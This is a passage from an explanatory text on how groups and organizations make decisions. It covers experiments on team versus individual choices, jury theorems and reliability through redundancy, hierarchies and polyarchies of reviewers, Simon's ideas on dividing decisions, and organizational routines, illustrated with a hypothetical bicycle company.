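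Teams were also better at refusing bad gambles. In half of the choices, one lottery had both the higher average payoff and the smaller spread. Teams picked it 73% of the time and individuals 56%. A majority vote among random trios of the individuals would have picked it 57% of the time, so voting alone doesn't explain the difference. Kuon and colleagues concluded from videos of the discussions that one member's objection could sometimes stop a bad gamble. If one objection had always been enough, teams would have picked the better lottery 88% of the time. Their actual rate was about halfway between 57% and 88%.

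### Patience and waiting

For *Patience and Time Consistency in Collective Decisions* (2013), Denant-Boemont, Diecidue and l'Haridon recruited 60 students in Rennes, put them into 12 groups of five, and brought them back twice at four-week intervals. At each session the students said how much money now would be as good to them as €100 some weeks later. Each group answered the same question about €500, to be shared equally. Without talking, group members showed one another their proposed figures in four straw polls and then voted, and the middle figure became the group's answer.

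The researchers called an answer patient if it gave the full amount, with nothing taken off for the wait. That was true of 42% of individual answers and 81% of group answers. The individuals' figures also shifted by a few percent depending on when the researchers asked, while the groups' figures stayed almost the same. Jackson and Yariv proved that a group that averages its members' preferences will tend to be inconsistent over time, and when Denant-Boemont and colleagues averaged the members' private figures, the result was inconsistent too. The real groups avoided this inconsistency by converging on the most patient answer, which was the full €500 every time.

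Group decisions mostly went against the impatient members. The group's decision was more patient than the member's own in 54% of cases and less patient in only 8%. Even when only two of the five members started out with the patient answer, the group adopted it 36% of the time. The experiment did not test the strongest temptation, money on the spot, because even the earliest payments arrived by bank transfer a day later.

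Groups also have to be consistent while they gather evidence. In *Individual and Collective Information Acquisition*, Reshidi, Lizzeri and colleagues (2022) paid people $2 for correctly guessing which of two equally likely states was true. A screen showed how likely each state was given the evidence so far, and each minute of waiting cost 40 cents. The best policy was to stop once one state reached a probability of 81%, however long that took. In the groups of three, everyone saw the same evidence and earned the same amount, so the voting rule should have made no difference.

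| | Average certainty when deciding | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy | 81% | 39 seconds |
| Individuals | 77% | 34 seconds |
| Majority rule | 73% | 23 seconds |
| Unanimity | 82% | 47 seconds |

Reshidi and colleagues also formed imaginary groups from people who had decided alone. The imaginary unanimous groups matched the real ones, so unanimity helped only because the group had to wait for its most cautious member. But the real majority groups were hastier than the imaginary ones. Under majority rule, two members can end the round before the third has voted, and the researchers suggest that people hurry to have a say. In every arrangement, people also settled for less certainty the longer they had waited. Several individuals passed up a guess with an almost 80% chance of being right, then gave up waiting when the odds were near even. The published version, *Sequential Sampling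 by Individuals and Groups* (2025), also finds that majority decisions are faster and less accurate, and that people do best under unanimity.

### Why reviewers disagree

Charness and Sutter (2012), in *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions*, conclude from economic experiments that groups are more likely than individuals to make the choices that standard game theory predicts. Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996), in *Bias in Judgment*, find no general pattern in the psychological research and argue that there can't be a simple answer to whether groups or individuals are more biased. Groups can reduce, repeat or increase their members' errors, depending mainly on how they reach a decision and how common the error already is among members.

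The following figures for groups of three illustrate their point. They assume that the members first form their opinions independently.

| How the group decides | Group errors if 30% of individuals err | Group errors if 70% of individuals err |
|---|---|---|
| It follows one member picked at random | 30% | 70% |
| It takes a majority vote | 22% | 78% |
| Any member with the right answer convinces the rest | 3% | 34% |

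The experiments above fit this account fairly well. Groups improve most on individuals when a member can demonstrate the answer, and they improve little or do worse when they mainly count votes.

Charness and Sutter's conclusion also rests partly on a standard other than consistency. Many of the experiments they cover are games in which people divide money or decide whether to trust one another, and the standard prediction for these games assumes that players are selfish as well as rational. *Are Groups More Rational than Individuals?* (Kugler, Kausel and Kocher, 2012) reviewed 25 years of such games and found that groups come closer to both assumptions. But being more selfish doesn't make a group more consistent, since someone who always gives half of the money to a stranger can be just as consistent as a group that always keeps everything.

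A direct test would measure how consistent the same group is across many choices. Cai (2025) registered such a test, *Collective Rationality*, with 40 groups of three and 40 groups of five. Each participant, and then each group, divides points between two risky accounts 25 times at varying exchange rates. The researchers then measure how far each set of 25 choices departs from what a single set of preferences could explain. The registry entry, last updated in October 2025, lists no results.

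### From student groups to organizations

Most of these groups were made up of students of equal rank who met for about an hour. Members earned the same amount as each other from the group's decision, so nobody could gain by misleading the others. In a firm, a sales manager may lose part of a budget if the better argument wins, and a junior analyst who spots a mistake may have to contradict a superior. Groups in hidden-profile experiments fail to share information even when nobody has a reason to hide it, and conflicts of interest would probably make that failure worse.

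Firms also have some advantages over student groups. They can select members who know the subject, keep records of past decisions, and assign one person to collect what everyone knows. What people learn in a group may also stay with them. In Rotterdam, students who had heard a good argument about the dominated lotteries kept using it when alone, although the experiment followed them for only a few more minutes.

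In the laboratory, the same three people also face both halves of a test on the same day. In the bicycle company, one committee might choose a safe design for the spring catalog, and six months later another might approve a long shot for an overseas market. Each committee could discuss its decision thoroughly and reach a sensible conclusion, yet the two decisions could still be inconsistent, and only someone who had seen both could notice.

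## Can checking and repetition make a reliable organization out of fallible people?

A committee whose members all want the same thing still makes mistakes. Organizations guard against mistakes by repeating the work. For example, a second engineer checks a drawing, three managers read the same proposal, and an auditor rechecks a bookkeeper's accounts. The organization may then be wrong less often, even though none of these people becomes a better judge. The gain depends on how the organization combines their judgments and whether the people tend to make the same mistakes.

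### Majorities of voters and of machine parts

The best-known argument for trusting majorities is the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem. Suppose an odd number of people vote on a question that has one right and one wrong answer. Each is right with the same probability, which is above one half, and their errors are independent, meaning that one person's mistake doesn't make anyone else's more or less likely. Under these conditions, a larger group is more likely to reach the right answer, and its chance of doing so approaches certainty as it grows. If each person is right 60% of the time, a majority vote is right 65% of the time in a group of three, 75% in a group of 11 and 98% in a group of 101. This is because the share of correct votes in a large group rarely strays far from 60%, so it rarely falls below half. If each person is right only 40% of the time, the effect reverses, and a majority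 vote in a group of 101 is right just 2% of the time.

Condorcet assumed that someone counts the votes without error. In a machine, the part that does the counting can fail as well. John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, treated error as "an essential part of the process" and looked for ways to build reliable machines anyway. The lectures appeared in print in 1956. One of the basic parts takes three inputs and passes on whatever the majority of them indicates. If each input is wrong with probability η, and the part itself gives the opposite of the correct output with probability ε, the output is wrong with probability

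ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

The last bracket is the chance that at least two of the three inputs are wrong. With ε at 1% and η at 10%, the output is wrong 3.7% of the time. Feeding three such outputs into another part of the same kind cuts the error to 1.4%, and further rounds bring it close to 1% but no lower, because the last part can always fail. With ε at 20%, the error instead rises from 10% to 22% in the first round and 27% in the second, then keeps climbing toward 50%, the same as a coin toss. By this formula, repetition stops working once the parts fail more than one time in six.

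To get below the 1% floor, von Neumann never let a result depend on a single part. Each signal travels on many lines, and extra parts called restoring organs regularly bring stray lines back into agreement with the majority. With enough lines, the chance of a wrong result can be as small as the designer likes, as long as the parts are reliable enough to begin with. Warren McCulloch, in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units*, recalls that von Neumann was unhappy with this condition because it required better neurons than he could expect in real brains. A firm with careless inspectors has the same difficulty, since their inspections may add more errors than they remove.

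### Reviewers in series and in parallel

Firms often pass a proposal from one reviewer to the next instead of holding a vote. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two ways of arranging the reviewers. In a hierarchy, every reviewer must approve a project. In a polyarchy, one approval is enough, because a project that one reviewer turns down can go to another. Sah and Stiglitz wanted to compare central planning with free markets, where an inventor whom one company rejects can try the next.

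Suppose each reviewer at the bicycle company accepts a good project with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.3, and that reviewers err independently.

| Arrangement | Good projects accepted | Bad projects accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 80% | 30% |
| Two reviewers, both must approve | 64% | 9% |
| Two reviewers, one approval is enough | 96% | 51% |
| Majority of three | 89.6% | 21.6% |

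In the hierarchy, both reviewers must accept a project, so a bad one gets through with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The polyarchy rejects a project only if both reviewers do, so it accepts a bad one with probability 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51. Compared with a single reviewer, the hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects (errors of commission) but rejects more good ones (errors of omission), and the polyarchy does the reverse. Only the majority of three makes fewer errors of both kinds than the single reviewer.

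The best arrangement depends on how common bad projects are and how much they cost. The next table shows the company's profit, in millions of dollars, from 100 proposals. Each bad project loses $1 million in all three cases.

| Arrangement | Half are good and gain $1 million each | A fifth are good and gain $1 million each | Half are good and gain $10 million each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 25.0 | −8.0 | 385.0 |
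| Both must approve | 27.5 | 5.6 | 315.5 |
| One approval is enough | 22.5 | −21.6 | 454.5 |
| Majority of three | 34.0 | 0.6 | 437.2 |

The hierarchy is best when bad projects are common. It would also be best if half of the projects were good but each bad one lost $4 million. The polyarchy is best when a missed opportunity costs far more than a failure. The ranking depends on the ratio of what the company would lose by accepting every bad project to what it would gain by accepting every good one. The majority is best while this ratio is between about 0.22 and 2.03, the polyarchy is better below that range, and the hierarchy is better above it.

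These profits leave out the cost of the reviewers' time. In the first case, a majority of three needs about 237 reviews for 100 proposals if the third person reads only those on which the first two disagree. That is 137 more reviews than a single reviewer needs, and it raises profit by $9 million, so the majority is worth using if a review costs less than about $66,000. Sah and Stiglitz analyzed this tradeoff in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) and worked out how large each kind of organization should be and how many approvals a committee should require.

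Real firms mix the two forms. Christensen and Knudsen (2010), in *Design of Decision-Making Organizations*, extended the analysis to every structure between a pure hierarchy and a pure polyarchy. They showed how to find the most reliable structure for a given number of people and applied the method to a bank. Kretschmer and Jaspersen (2020), in *The Efficiency of Mediocrity*, also concluded that a structure can be the best overall without being the best at avoiding either kind of error.

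Combining checking with repetition can make a group much more reliable. Suppose four reviewers work in two pairs, and a project passes if both members of either pair approve. They accept 87% of good projects and 17% of bad ones. If each reviewer is replaced by a group of four organized the same way, the resulting 16 people accept 94% of good projects and 6% of bad ones. A theorem by Edward Moore and Claude Shannon shows more generally that, with enough components, the right structure can be as reliable as anyone wants. In *Fallibility in Human Organizations*, Sah (1991) sees little use for the theorem in organizations, because complete reliability takes infinitely many components, which to an economist means infinite cost.

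### Evidence from mutual funds

These predictions are hard to test on firms, which seldom keep records of the good projects they turned down. Mutual funds are an exception, since anyone can look up how the stocks they didn't buy performed. In *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance*, Csaszar (2012) studied 609 stock funds that made 153,457 purchases between late 2004 and early 2007. According to descriptions by the research firm Morningstar, 324 had a single manager and 52 divided the money among managers who each bought stocks independently. Csaszar classed the other 233 as deciding by consensus, partly by assuming that managers decide together when the description doesn't explain how they divide the work.

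Funds with independent managers bought an average of 26 stocks per quarter, compared with 16 for consensus funds. As Sah and Stiglitz's model predicts, the independent managers missed fewer of the stocks that went on to do well and bought more of those that did badly. But when Csaszar added the two kinds of error together, none of the three structures did better than picking stocks at random. This also fits the model. If reviewers are as likely to accept a bad stock as a good one, any arrangement of them will be too, so structure can change only how many stocks the fund buys.

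The evidence on errors is weaker than the evidence on the number of purchases. Structure alone explained less than 1% of the variation in either kind of error. Csaszar compared each fund with random portfolios of the same size. By that measure, a fund can buy more losers and miss fewer winners only if its stocks moved further in both directions. A preference for volatile stocks could produce the same pattern, although Csaszar adjusted for market risk and investment style.

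Outside finance, the two errors are seldom equally harmful. Csaszar mentions that new product proposals at Procter & Gamble often went through more than 40 reviews before reaching the chief executive. If each of 40 reviewers independently passed 98% of good proposals, only 45% of the good proposals would pass all 40 reviews.

### Mistakes that reviewers share

The calculations so far assume independent errors. Suppose the second reviewer in the bicycle company's hierarchy sees the first one's approval and repeats it half the time. The pair now accepts 19.5% of bad projects instead of 9%. If the second reviewer always repeats the approval, the company pays two reviewers but accepts 30% of bad projects, the same as with one.

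Reviewers can also make the same mistake without seeing each other's verdicts. If they all read the sales staff's inflated forecast, they will all overrate a project that depends on high sales. If each reviewer had a 90% chance of accepting such a project when it is bad, a majority of three would accept it 97% of the time, so adding reviewers makes a systematic error more likely.

The same problem limits Condorcet's theorem. In each row of the following table, a person working alone is right 60% of the time on average. In the second and third rows, everyone sees the same misleading evidence on some questions.

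| Each person's chance of being right | One person | Majority of 3 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on every question | 60% | 65% | 98% |
| 70% on three-quarters of questions, 30% on the rest | 60% | 64% | 75% |
| 96% on two-fifths of questions, 36% on the rest | 60% | 58% | 40% |

A large group chooses the answer its evidence favors on almost every question, so it is wrong when that evidence misleads most people. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann see a tension between the theorem's two assumptions. People who rely on the same evidence may make independent errors in interpreting it, but then they aren't all more likely than not to be right on every question. Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore reject the conclusion that huge groups are infallible and keep the weaker one that larger groups are more reliable. The second row fits that view, but the third doesn't because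 most people are misled on most of its questions.

A firm can reduce shared errors by hiding the first reviewer's verdict from the second, or by giving the second a forecast from someone outside the sales department. One extra reviewer with different information may help more than ten who read the same file.

### Reviewers who know that others will check

People may also judge differently once they are part of a structure. A reviewer who knows that a second person must also approve should be more lenient, or the two will reject too many good projects. But a reviewer may also just take less care. If each of the two reviewers relaxes enough to accept 55% of bad projects, the pair accepts about 30%, which is no better than one careful reviewer working alone.

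*Context and Aggregation* (Christensen, Dahl and colleagues, 2021) reports a laboratory experiment with 176 participants that tested how people adapt. Participants saw images of a red circle and had to learn from experience how its size and position determined whether accepting the image would win or lose money. After 100 practice images, they judged 200 more, either alone or in pairs whose members couldn't talk to each other.

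By the last 50 images, people working alone were right 87% of the time, two-person hierarchies 82% and polyarchies 86%. People working alone accepted 11% of bad images. If errors were independent, a hierarchy of two such people would have accepted about 1%, but the real hierarchies accepted 7%. They also rejected 29% of good images, compared with 15% for people working alone. The two members' errors probably overlapped somewhat, since a borderline image is hard for everyone.

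Members of hierarchies became more lenient, as they should, but not enough to make up for the double check. They also became worse at telling good images from bad. Christensen and colleagues attribute this partly to poor feedback. A pair learned whether an image was good only after accepting it, and the second reviewer saw only what the first had let through. Free riding may have contributed, but the researchers doubt it was the main cause. Judgment also seemed to get worse in polyarchies where only the person who accepted an image got the payoff, but that drop could be due to chance.

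People in polyarchies didn't become stricter, though they should have, since a bad image had two chances to get through. The researchers suggest that members of a hierarchy notice their dependence on each other because both must agree to accept an image, whereas either member of a polyarchy can accept one alone.

### Reliability without coherence

Repeated review makes an organization more likely to reach the same verdict when it judges the same project again. If a single reviewer at the bicycle company judged a good project twice, starting afresh each time, the two verdicts would differ 32% of the time. If three reviewers decided by majority vote, their two verdicts would differ 19% of the time. Some apparent reversals in a firm's decisions are therefore only random error, which repeated review reduces.

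But repetition can't settle a disagreement about goals. As Dietrich and Spiekermann point out, jury theorems assume that one alternative is objectively correct. When Anna, Ben and Carla's majority votes on the factory, the advertising campaign and the loan form a circle, none of them has made a mistake, and repeating the votes would produce the same circle.

More careful review can make two parts of a firm disagree more often. A machine guard that costs $100,000 per injury prevented is worth buying under the northern plant manager's limit of $200,000 but not under the southern manager's limit of $50,000. If each plant has one reviewer with the error rates above, the plants reach different decisions 62% of the time. With three reviewers deciding by majority at each plant, the figure rises to 72%, because each plant applies its own standard more faithfully. Adding more independent reviewers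 would push it toward 100%.

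## How does dividing a decision make it manageable?

An organization can divide a decision so that each person has to think about only one part, whereas three reviewers who read the same proposal each have to judge all of it. Dividing decisions was Simon's main explanation of how people with limited minds manage large tasks. It works well when the parts have little effect on one another, and much less well when they have a large effect.

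### From a broad aim to a single act

*Administrative Behavior* describes purposeful action as a chain of means and ends. For example, someone takes a step to reach a mailbox, goes to the mailbox to send a letter, and sends the letter to tell a friend something. Each link is a means to the next and an end for the one before it. In an organization, different people can be responsible for different links.

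For example, a city council may want fewer deaths and less damage from fire. That aim is too broad to guide a firefighter at a burning house, so the fire service divides it into narrower aims.

| Who decides | What they take as given | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| City council | Tax revenue and voters' wishes | To spend $20 million a year on protecting people and buildings from fire |
| Fire chief | That aim and that budget | Where to put stations, how large crews should be, when crews may enter a building |
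| Captain at the fire | The crew, the equipment and the chief's rules | To use a hose and go in through the back door |
| Firefighter | The captain's order | Where to point the water |

The middle column lists each person's decision premises. Simon (1946) points out in *The Proverbs of Administration* that officers with more expertise, not the firefighter, choose between a two-inch hose and an extinguisher. The firefighter can then concentrate on the fire. The chief has a narrower problem too, because the council has already decided how much the city needs fire engines compared with parks.

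Some premises are about values and others about facts. In an example that Simonsen quotes from Simon, a park foreman chooses among cutting grass, planting and repairing roads. The legislature and the public set the standards of appearance and cleanliness, while the facts come from budgets, work methods and unit costs. The foreman still has to decide what to do, but with far fewer things to consider.

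People also pass premises upward and sideways. A firefighter may be the first to notice that a floor is sagging and needs to tell the captain. If the bicycle company is thinking of launching an electric model, its engineers estimate the cost, its sales staff the demand, and its lawyers the risk of a patent dispute. Simon compared this to assembling a product from parts that different departments make. Decisions are in one way easier to divide than physical work, because a company can combine a lawyer's knowledge with an engineer's but usually can't combine one worker's sharp eyesight with another's steady hand.

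### Why people accept the premises

In Simon's definition, people accept authority when they let someone else's decision guide them without examining its merits. Authority can therefore run in any direction. An executive who lets a secretary choose the filing cabinets, and doesn't review the choice, accepts the secretary's authority.

Simon's definition is close to that of Chester Barnard, a telephone executive who wrote about management. Barnard observed that employees follow orders without question only within certain limits. He called this range the zone of indifference, and Simon called it the zone of acceptance. A mechanic at the bicycle company may build racing bikes on Monday and children's bikes on Tuesday without asking why, but refuse to sign a safety certificate for a bike that nobody has tested. Simon thought that habit, leadership and a shared purpose secure obedience at least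 as much as the threat of punishment does.

Authority can help even when the person in charge has no special wisdom. If ten people build a boat from ten different plans, it probably won't be very seaworthy. They would do better to agree on one design, even a mediocre one.

Training supplies the premises of decisions in advance. A captain can't stand beside every firefighter, but firefighters who have practiced in smoke-filled rooms need fewer orders. Simon saw training as an alternative to supervision, and thought it useful wherever the same elements come up in many decisions.

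Communication is less dependable. Simon thought that many of head office's instructions were lost on the way to the people meant to carry them out. In his commentary for the 1997 edition, he argued that organizations now have plenty of information but too little time to attend to it. A good communication system therefore has to filter out most of the messages people could receive.

People also come to identify with their organization, or with their part of it, and judge options by their effects on that group. Simon considered this essential. He criticized economists who explain organizations only by employment contracts, because rewards and penalties alone produce little more than the minimum work. Identification also limits what people have to consider, so a health officer can think about disease without weighing every other human value.

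### Parts that interact weakly

Dividing a decision saves effort only if people can settle their parts more or less separately. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) called a system nearly decomposable when the interactions between its parts are weak, though not negligible, compared with those inside each part.

His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, fairly good insulation between rooms, and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. Suppose it has two rooms, each with two cubicles of equal size, at 24°C and 16°C in the first room and 14°C and 6°C in the second. A few hours later, the first room is close to 20°C throughout and the second is close to 10°C. Several days later, the whole building is close to 15°C. Each room settles almost independently of the other in the short run, and in the long run the rooms affect each other only through their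 average temperatures.

Simon compared departments to the rooms, since most people deal mainly with a few colleagues. The manager of the bicycle company's wheel plant needs to know which wheel machines are out of order this morning, but usually needs to know only how many frames the frame plant will ship this week and in which sizes.

Simon illustrated the benefit of such a structure with two imaginary watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Customers keep interrupting them with telephone calls. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls apart and he has to start again. Hora puts together stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only his work on the current unit.

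Suppose the chance of an interruption is p each time a watchmaker adds a part. To complete an assembly of n parts, he must first reach n − 1 parts and then add one more. With probability p, the last step fails and he is back at the beginning. If E(n) is the average number of steps he needs, then E(n) = E(n − 1) + 1 + p × E(n), and therefore

E(n) = [1/(1 − p)ⁿ − 1] / p

With p at 1%, Tempus needs about 2,316,000 steps per watch. Hora needs 10.57 steps for each assembly of ten. Each watch takes 111 assemblies (100 small units, 10 larger ones and the watch itself), so he needs about 1,174 steps and is about 2,000 times as fast. At ten seconds a step, Hora finishes a watch in a little over three hours, while Tempus needs 268 days of nonstop work.

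Simon's own rough estimate of Hora's advantage was a factor of 4,000. He counted five parts for each of Hora's attempts, which is about how many are lost when an attempt is interrupted. But nine in ten attempts succeed and use all ten parts, so the average is about 9.6. Correcting this roughly halves Hora's advantage.

Hora's advantage also depends heavily on how often the phone rings. If the chance of an interruption is 0.1% per part, Hora is only about 1.5 times as fast. If nobody calls, Tempus is faster, because he needs 1,000 steps and Hora needs 1,110.

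Organizations face interruptions too, such as a supplier's bankruptcy or the departure of an expert. A firm with stable parts can repair the damaged one and keep the rest. Simon suggested that Alexander the Great's empire also had stable parts. When Alexander died, it broke up into some of the large states he had assembled it from.

In another of Simon's examples, which is closer to decision-making, a burglar tries to open a safe that has ten dials with 100 settings each. Trying combinations blindly takes about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, it takes about 500. A department that can tell whether its own part of a decision is right has a similar advantage. But the click would help little if the correct setting for one dial depended on the positions of the others.

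### What each person needs to know

Economists later built formal models of divided decisions. Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner's *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972) is about groups whose members all want the same result but have different information. Each member needs a rule for acting on what they know, and the team looks for the combination of rules that works best on average.

Suppose the bicycle company has two sales managers, one in the north and one in the south. Each receives an offer for one batch of bicycles. The offer is equally likely to be $24,000 or $36,000, regardless of what the other manager is offered. The factory can make one batch for $20,000, but a second may cost more because of overtime. The managers can either answer immediately or call each other first.

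| Cost of a second batch | Best rules without a call | Average profit without a call | Average profit with a call |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | Both accept any offer | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| $30,000 | Both accept only $36,000 | $13,500 | $14,500 |
| $50,000 | One accepts any offer, the other none | $10,000 | $13,000 |

When both batches cost the same, neither manager's best answer depends on the other's offer, so a call is worth nothing. When the second batch costs $30,000, both managers should accept only the higher price, but the company then sells nothing if both offers are low. A call would let them sell one batch in that case, which adds an average of $1,000. When the second batch costs $50,000, it always loses money. Without a call, the company should let only one manager sell, and a call is worth $3,000. The managers share a goal throughout, but the best way to divide the decision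 depends on how strongly their choices interact.

Luis Garicano's *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000) explains why organizations pass hard problems upward. Workers learn to solve common problems and refer the rest to a manager, who can solve rarer ones and may refer the rarest further up. This lets the firm teach the rare solutions to a few people instead of everyone.

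Suppose each worker at the bicycle company meets one machine fault an hour and can fix 80% of them. A manager can fix another 15% and spends 15 minutes on each referral, whether or not it ends in a repair. Each worker refers one fault every five hours, which takes three minutes of the manager's time per hour. One manager can therefore support 20 workers. Together they fix 95% of the faults, although only one of the 21 people knows how to fix the rarer ones.

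In Garicano's model, a worker who can't solve a problem also can't tell who can, so the worker can't go straight to the right specialist. The model also implies that faster communication can reduce how much workers need to know. If each referral takes half as much of the manager's time, the same manager can support 20 workers who fix only 60% of the faults, as long as the manager learns to fix the rest.

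### When the subgoal replaces the aim

People who have a subgoal may pursue it even when it no longer serves the larger aim. For example, the bicycle company's purchasing department aims to buy parts cheaply. It switches to a chain that costs $3 less, saving $150,000 on 50,000 bicycles. The new chains break more often, and the repair department spends an extra $400,000, but the purchasing department has still met its goal because the repairs come out of another budget.

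Simon regarded this as the main harm of identification. He thought that loyalty makes almost any department head unfit to weigh the department's financial needs against those of others, so an organization needs a central budget office without such loyalties. He also thought the bias did more harm higher up, where administrators have to balance a wider range of values.

In 1958, DeWitt Dearborn and Simon tested whether people's departments also affect what they notice. They gave 23 executives from a manufacturing company a long description of a steel company and asked each to name its most important problem. Five of the six sales executives named sales, compared with five of the other 17. Four of the five production executives named the company's organization, compared with four of the other 18.

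Later studies found a weaker or more complicated pattern. In *Selectivity and selective perception* (1988), James Walsh examined managers' entire work histories and how they handled an ill-defined problem, and did not find them to be narrow thinkers. In *Functional Background as A Determinant of Executives' Selective Perception* (1995), Waller, Huber and Glick found that top executives' work experience affected which changes they noticed in their organizations' effectiveness, but not which changes they noticed in their organizations' surroundings.

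Beyer, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (1997), in *The selective perception of managers revisited*, repeated both Dearborn and Simon's study and Walsh's, and traced the disagreement to differences in procedure. Managers saw a wider range of problems when the researchers encouraged them to list more, so Dearborn and Simon may have made their executives look narrower than they were by asking for only one. Their result still matters, because a busy executive may well act on the first problem that comes to mind. Beyer and colleagues also found that experience in an area was more often associated with overlooking certain problems than with noticing them.

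People in the same firm can see it very differently. Starbuck and Mezias (1996), in *Opening Pandora's Box*, describe a review of scores of studies in which members of the same firm disagreed so much about its structure and culture that averaging their answers was meaningless. Their views seemed to vary with job and rank, and people of higher rank generally had more favorable views. Starbuck and Mezias warn that questionnaires can create some of this disagreement. Two managers may both know that their industry grew by 10%, but one calls it "dynamic" and the other "static" because they are used to different rates of growth.

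### Interactions that nobody is responsible for

Any way of dividing the work separates some people who need to coordinate. A city can assign each nurse to a district to do everything from school examinations to tuberculosis care, or it can have different nurses for each task. The first plan makes it easier to notice that a sick child's parents are sick too, and the second lets nurses develop special skills. Simon complained that the administrative theory of his time recommended specialization without saying which kind. In one of his examples, the county board of education controlled health work in schools, the health department had no say in it, and the two programs had little or no coordination. Moving the school program into the health department would bring the medical staff together but could separate the school medical staff from the teachers, who see the children every day.

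Simon was optimistic about combining the work of specialists. He cited a 1923 account of how the British navy designed a battleship, in which experts of every kind contributed without being hindered by the lines of authority. *Herbert Simon's theories of organizations* finds this hard to reconcile with most accounts of the Second World War. Its example is Patrick Blackett, who struggled to base the fight against submarines on scientific methods while another government scientist, Frederick Lindemann, interfered.

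Even people who cooperate willingly can miss an interaction between their choices. Suppose the bicycle company could earn an extra $3 million by switching to disc brakes, which need new frames from one plant and new wheels from the other. Either change alone would lose $1 million, because the new parts don't suit the old ones. Each plant tests its own change with the other plant's current product, finds it loses money, and drops the idea.

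A manager in charge of both plants could order the two changes together, but would first have to hear about them. If each manager supervises only a few people, a question about two distant units has to pass up through several levels to reach someone responsible for both, and the answer has to come back down. Fewer levels shorten this process, but each manager then supervises more people and has less time for each one. People at the two plants could also talk directly, if someone at the frame plant suspected that the new frames had failed only because of the wheels.

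## What do routines and standard operating procedures do?

The managers of the bicycle company's two plants can't call each other about every shipment. But most of what they would discuss comes up every week, so they can settle it once. The frames leave on Tuesday, the wheels leave on Wednesday, and either plant calls the other if it is more than 200 short. This is a routine, a repeated pattern of action that several people carry out. If someone writes it down, it becomes a standard operating procedure.

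People who follow a routine act consistently even if their preferences conflict. But people who pick the best action every time also act consistently, as long as their situation stays the same. Cohen (2012), in *Perceiving and Remembering Routine Action*, repeats Simon's point that the two can be told apart when circumstances change, because optimizers soon change their behavior, while people who follow a routine often carry on as before.

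### Stored responses

In *Organizations*, March and Simon called a learned response to a familiar signal a performance program. When the alarm sounds in a fire station, for example, the crew doesn't discuss whether to go or who will drive. *What Is Routine Dynamics?*, by Feldman, Pentland and colleagues, summarizes the effect as eliminating search and simplifying choice.

A program can contain reasoning that the people who follow it don't have to repeat. Suppose the bicycle company uses 400 sets of brake pads a week and a delivery takes three weeks. An engineer worked out that 600 spare sets would cover most delays, so the stock clerk orders more whenever the stock falls to 1,800 sets, which is three weeks' use plus the spares. Any clerk who follows this rule, whether nervous or careless, will place the same order on the same day, and the warehouse staff can plan for it.

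Researchers disagree about how automatic an action must be to count as a routine. Cohen, Burkhart and colleagues (1996), in *Routines and Other Recurring Action Patterns of Organizations*, report a workshop at which some participants wanted to reserve the word for action without deliberation. Others would include deliberate choices, because managers learn a method of choosing early in their careers and tend to stick to it. One commentator gave the example of kanban, a factory system in which workers make more parts only when a card authorizes it. The workers rely on habits they couldn't fully describe, as well as explicit rules and a carefully arranged workplace.

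### Memory and truce

Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter gave routines two further functions in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). One is to serve as the memory of organizations, which they said "remember by doing". Perhaps nobody at the wheel plant could write down everything that goes into a good wheel. The person who laces the spokes knows one part, the person who tightens them knows another, and each one's finished work signals the next to start. If the lacer leaves, the others soon notice what the replacement is doing wrong. The plant can keep making the same wheel after all the original workers have gone, but it may lose the skill if it stops making that wheel for a few years.

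Nelson and Winter also described routines as a truce between people with different interests. Suppose the bicycle company's sales staff want every rush order built at once, while the production manager wants long runs of a single model. After many quarrels, they agree to build rush orders on Fridays. Neither side thinks this is ideal, but each fears it could lose more by reopening the argument. As a result, the company handles rush orders consistently but finds the rule hard to improve.

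In a study published in 2010, Mark Zbaracki and Mark Bergen observed a truce of this kind collapse at a manufacturing company. The sales and marketing staff handled small price changes by routine, but a plan for a large cut in list prices brought their conflict into the open.

### Prices in a department store

To test how far written rules could reproduce a firm's decisions, Cyert and March studied one department of a large store for *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* and wrote a computer program that set prices as its buyer did. For ordinary goods, the program divided the cost by 0.6 and moved the result to the nearest price ending in 95 cents, so an item that cost the store $6 came to $10 and sold for $9.95. The program priced goods that competitors didn't carry one step higher and gave imports a larger markup. If an item sold badly, it usually took a third off the price and rounded down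 to an ending of 85 cents, so the $9.95 item dropped to $5.85. The program used separate rules for regular sales.

They then compared the program's prices with the store's and counted a prediction as correct only if it matched to the cent.

| Kind of price | Prices tested | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| New goods | 197 | 188 (95%) |
| Regular sales | 58 | 56 (97%) |
| Markdowns | 159 | 140 (88%) |

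These figures are impressive for such simple rules, but the program's task was easier than the buyer's. It received each item's cost and category, and it didn't have to decide which goods customers would want. The results also come from a single department.

They also don't prove that the store was failing to maximize profit. Dividing the cost by 0.6 gives the most profitable price if a 1% price increase always reduces sales by 2.5%. That is very unlikely to hold for every ordinary item in the department, but the test didn't measure demand, so it can't rule this out. A better test would be to change the situation and check whether the rule changed too.

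### A card game for two

Experimenters can make that change deliberately. Cohen and Bacdayan (1994), in *Organizational Routines Are Stored as Procedural Memory*, had pairs of people play a card game that they could win only by cooperating. Egidi (1994), in *Routines, Hierarchies of Problems, Procedural Behaviour*, describes the rules and reports a replication in which 32 pairs each played the same 40 hands.

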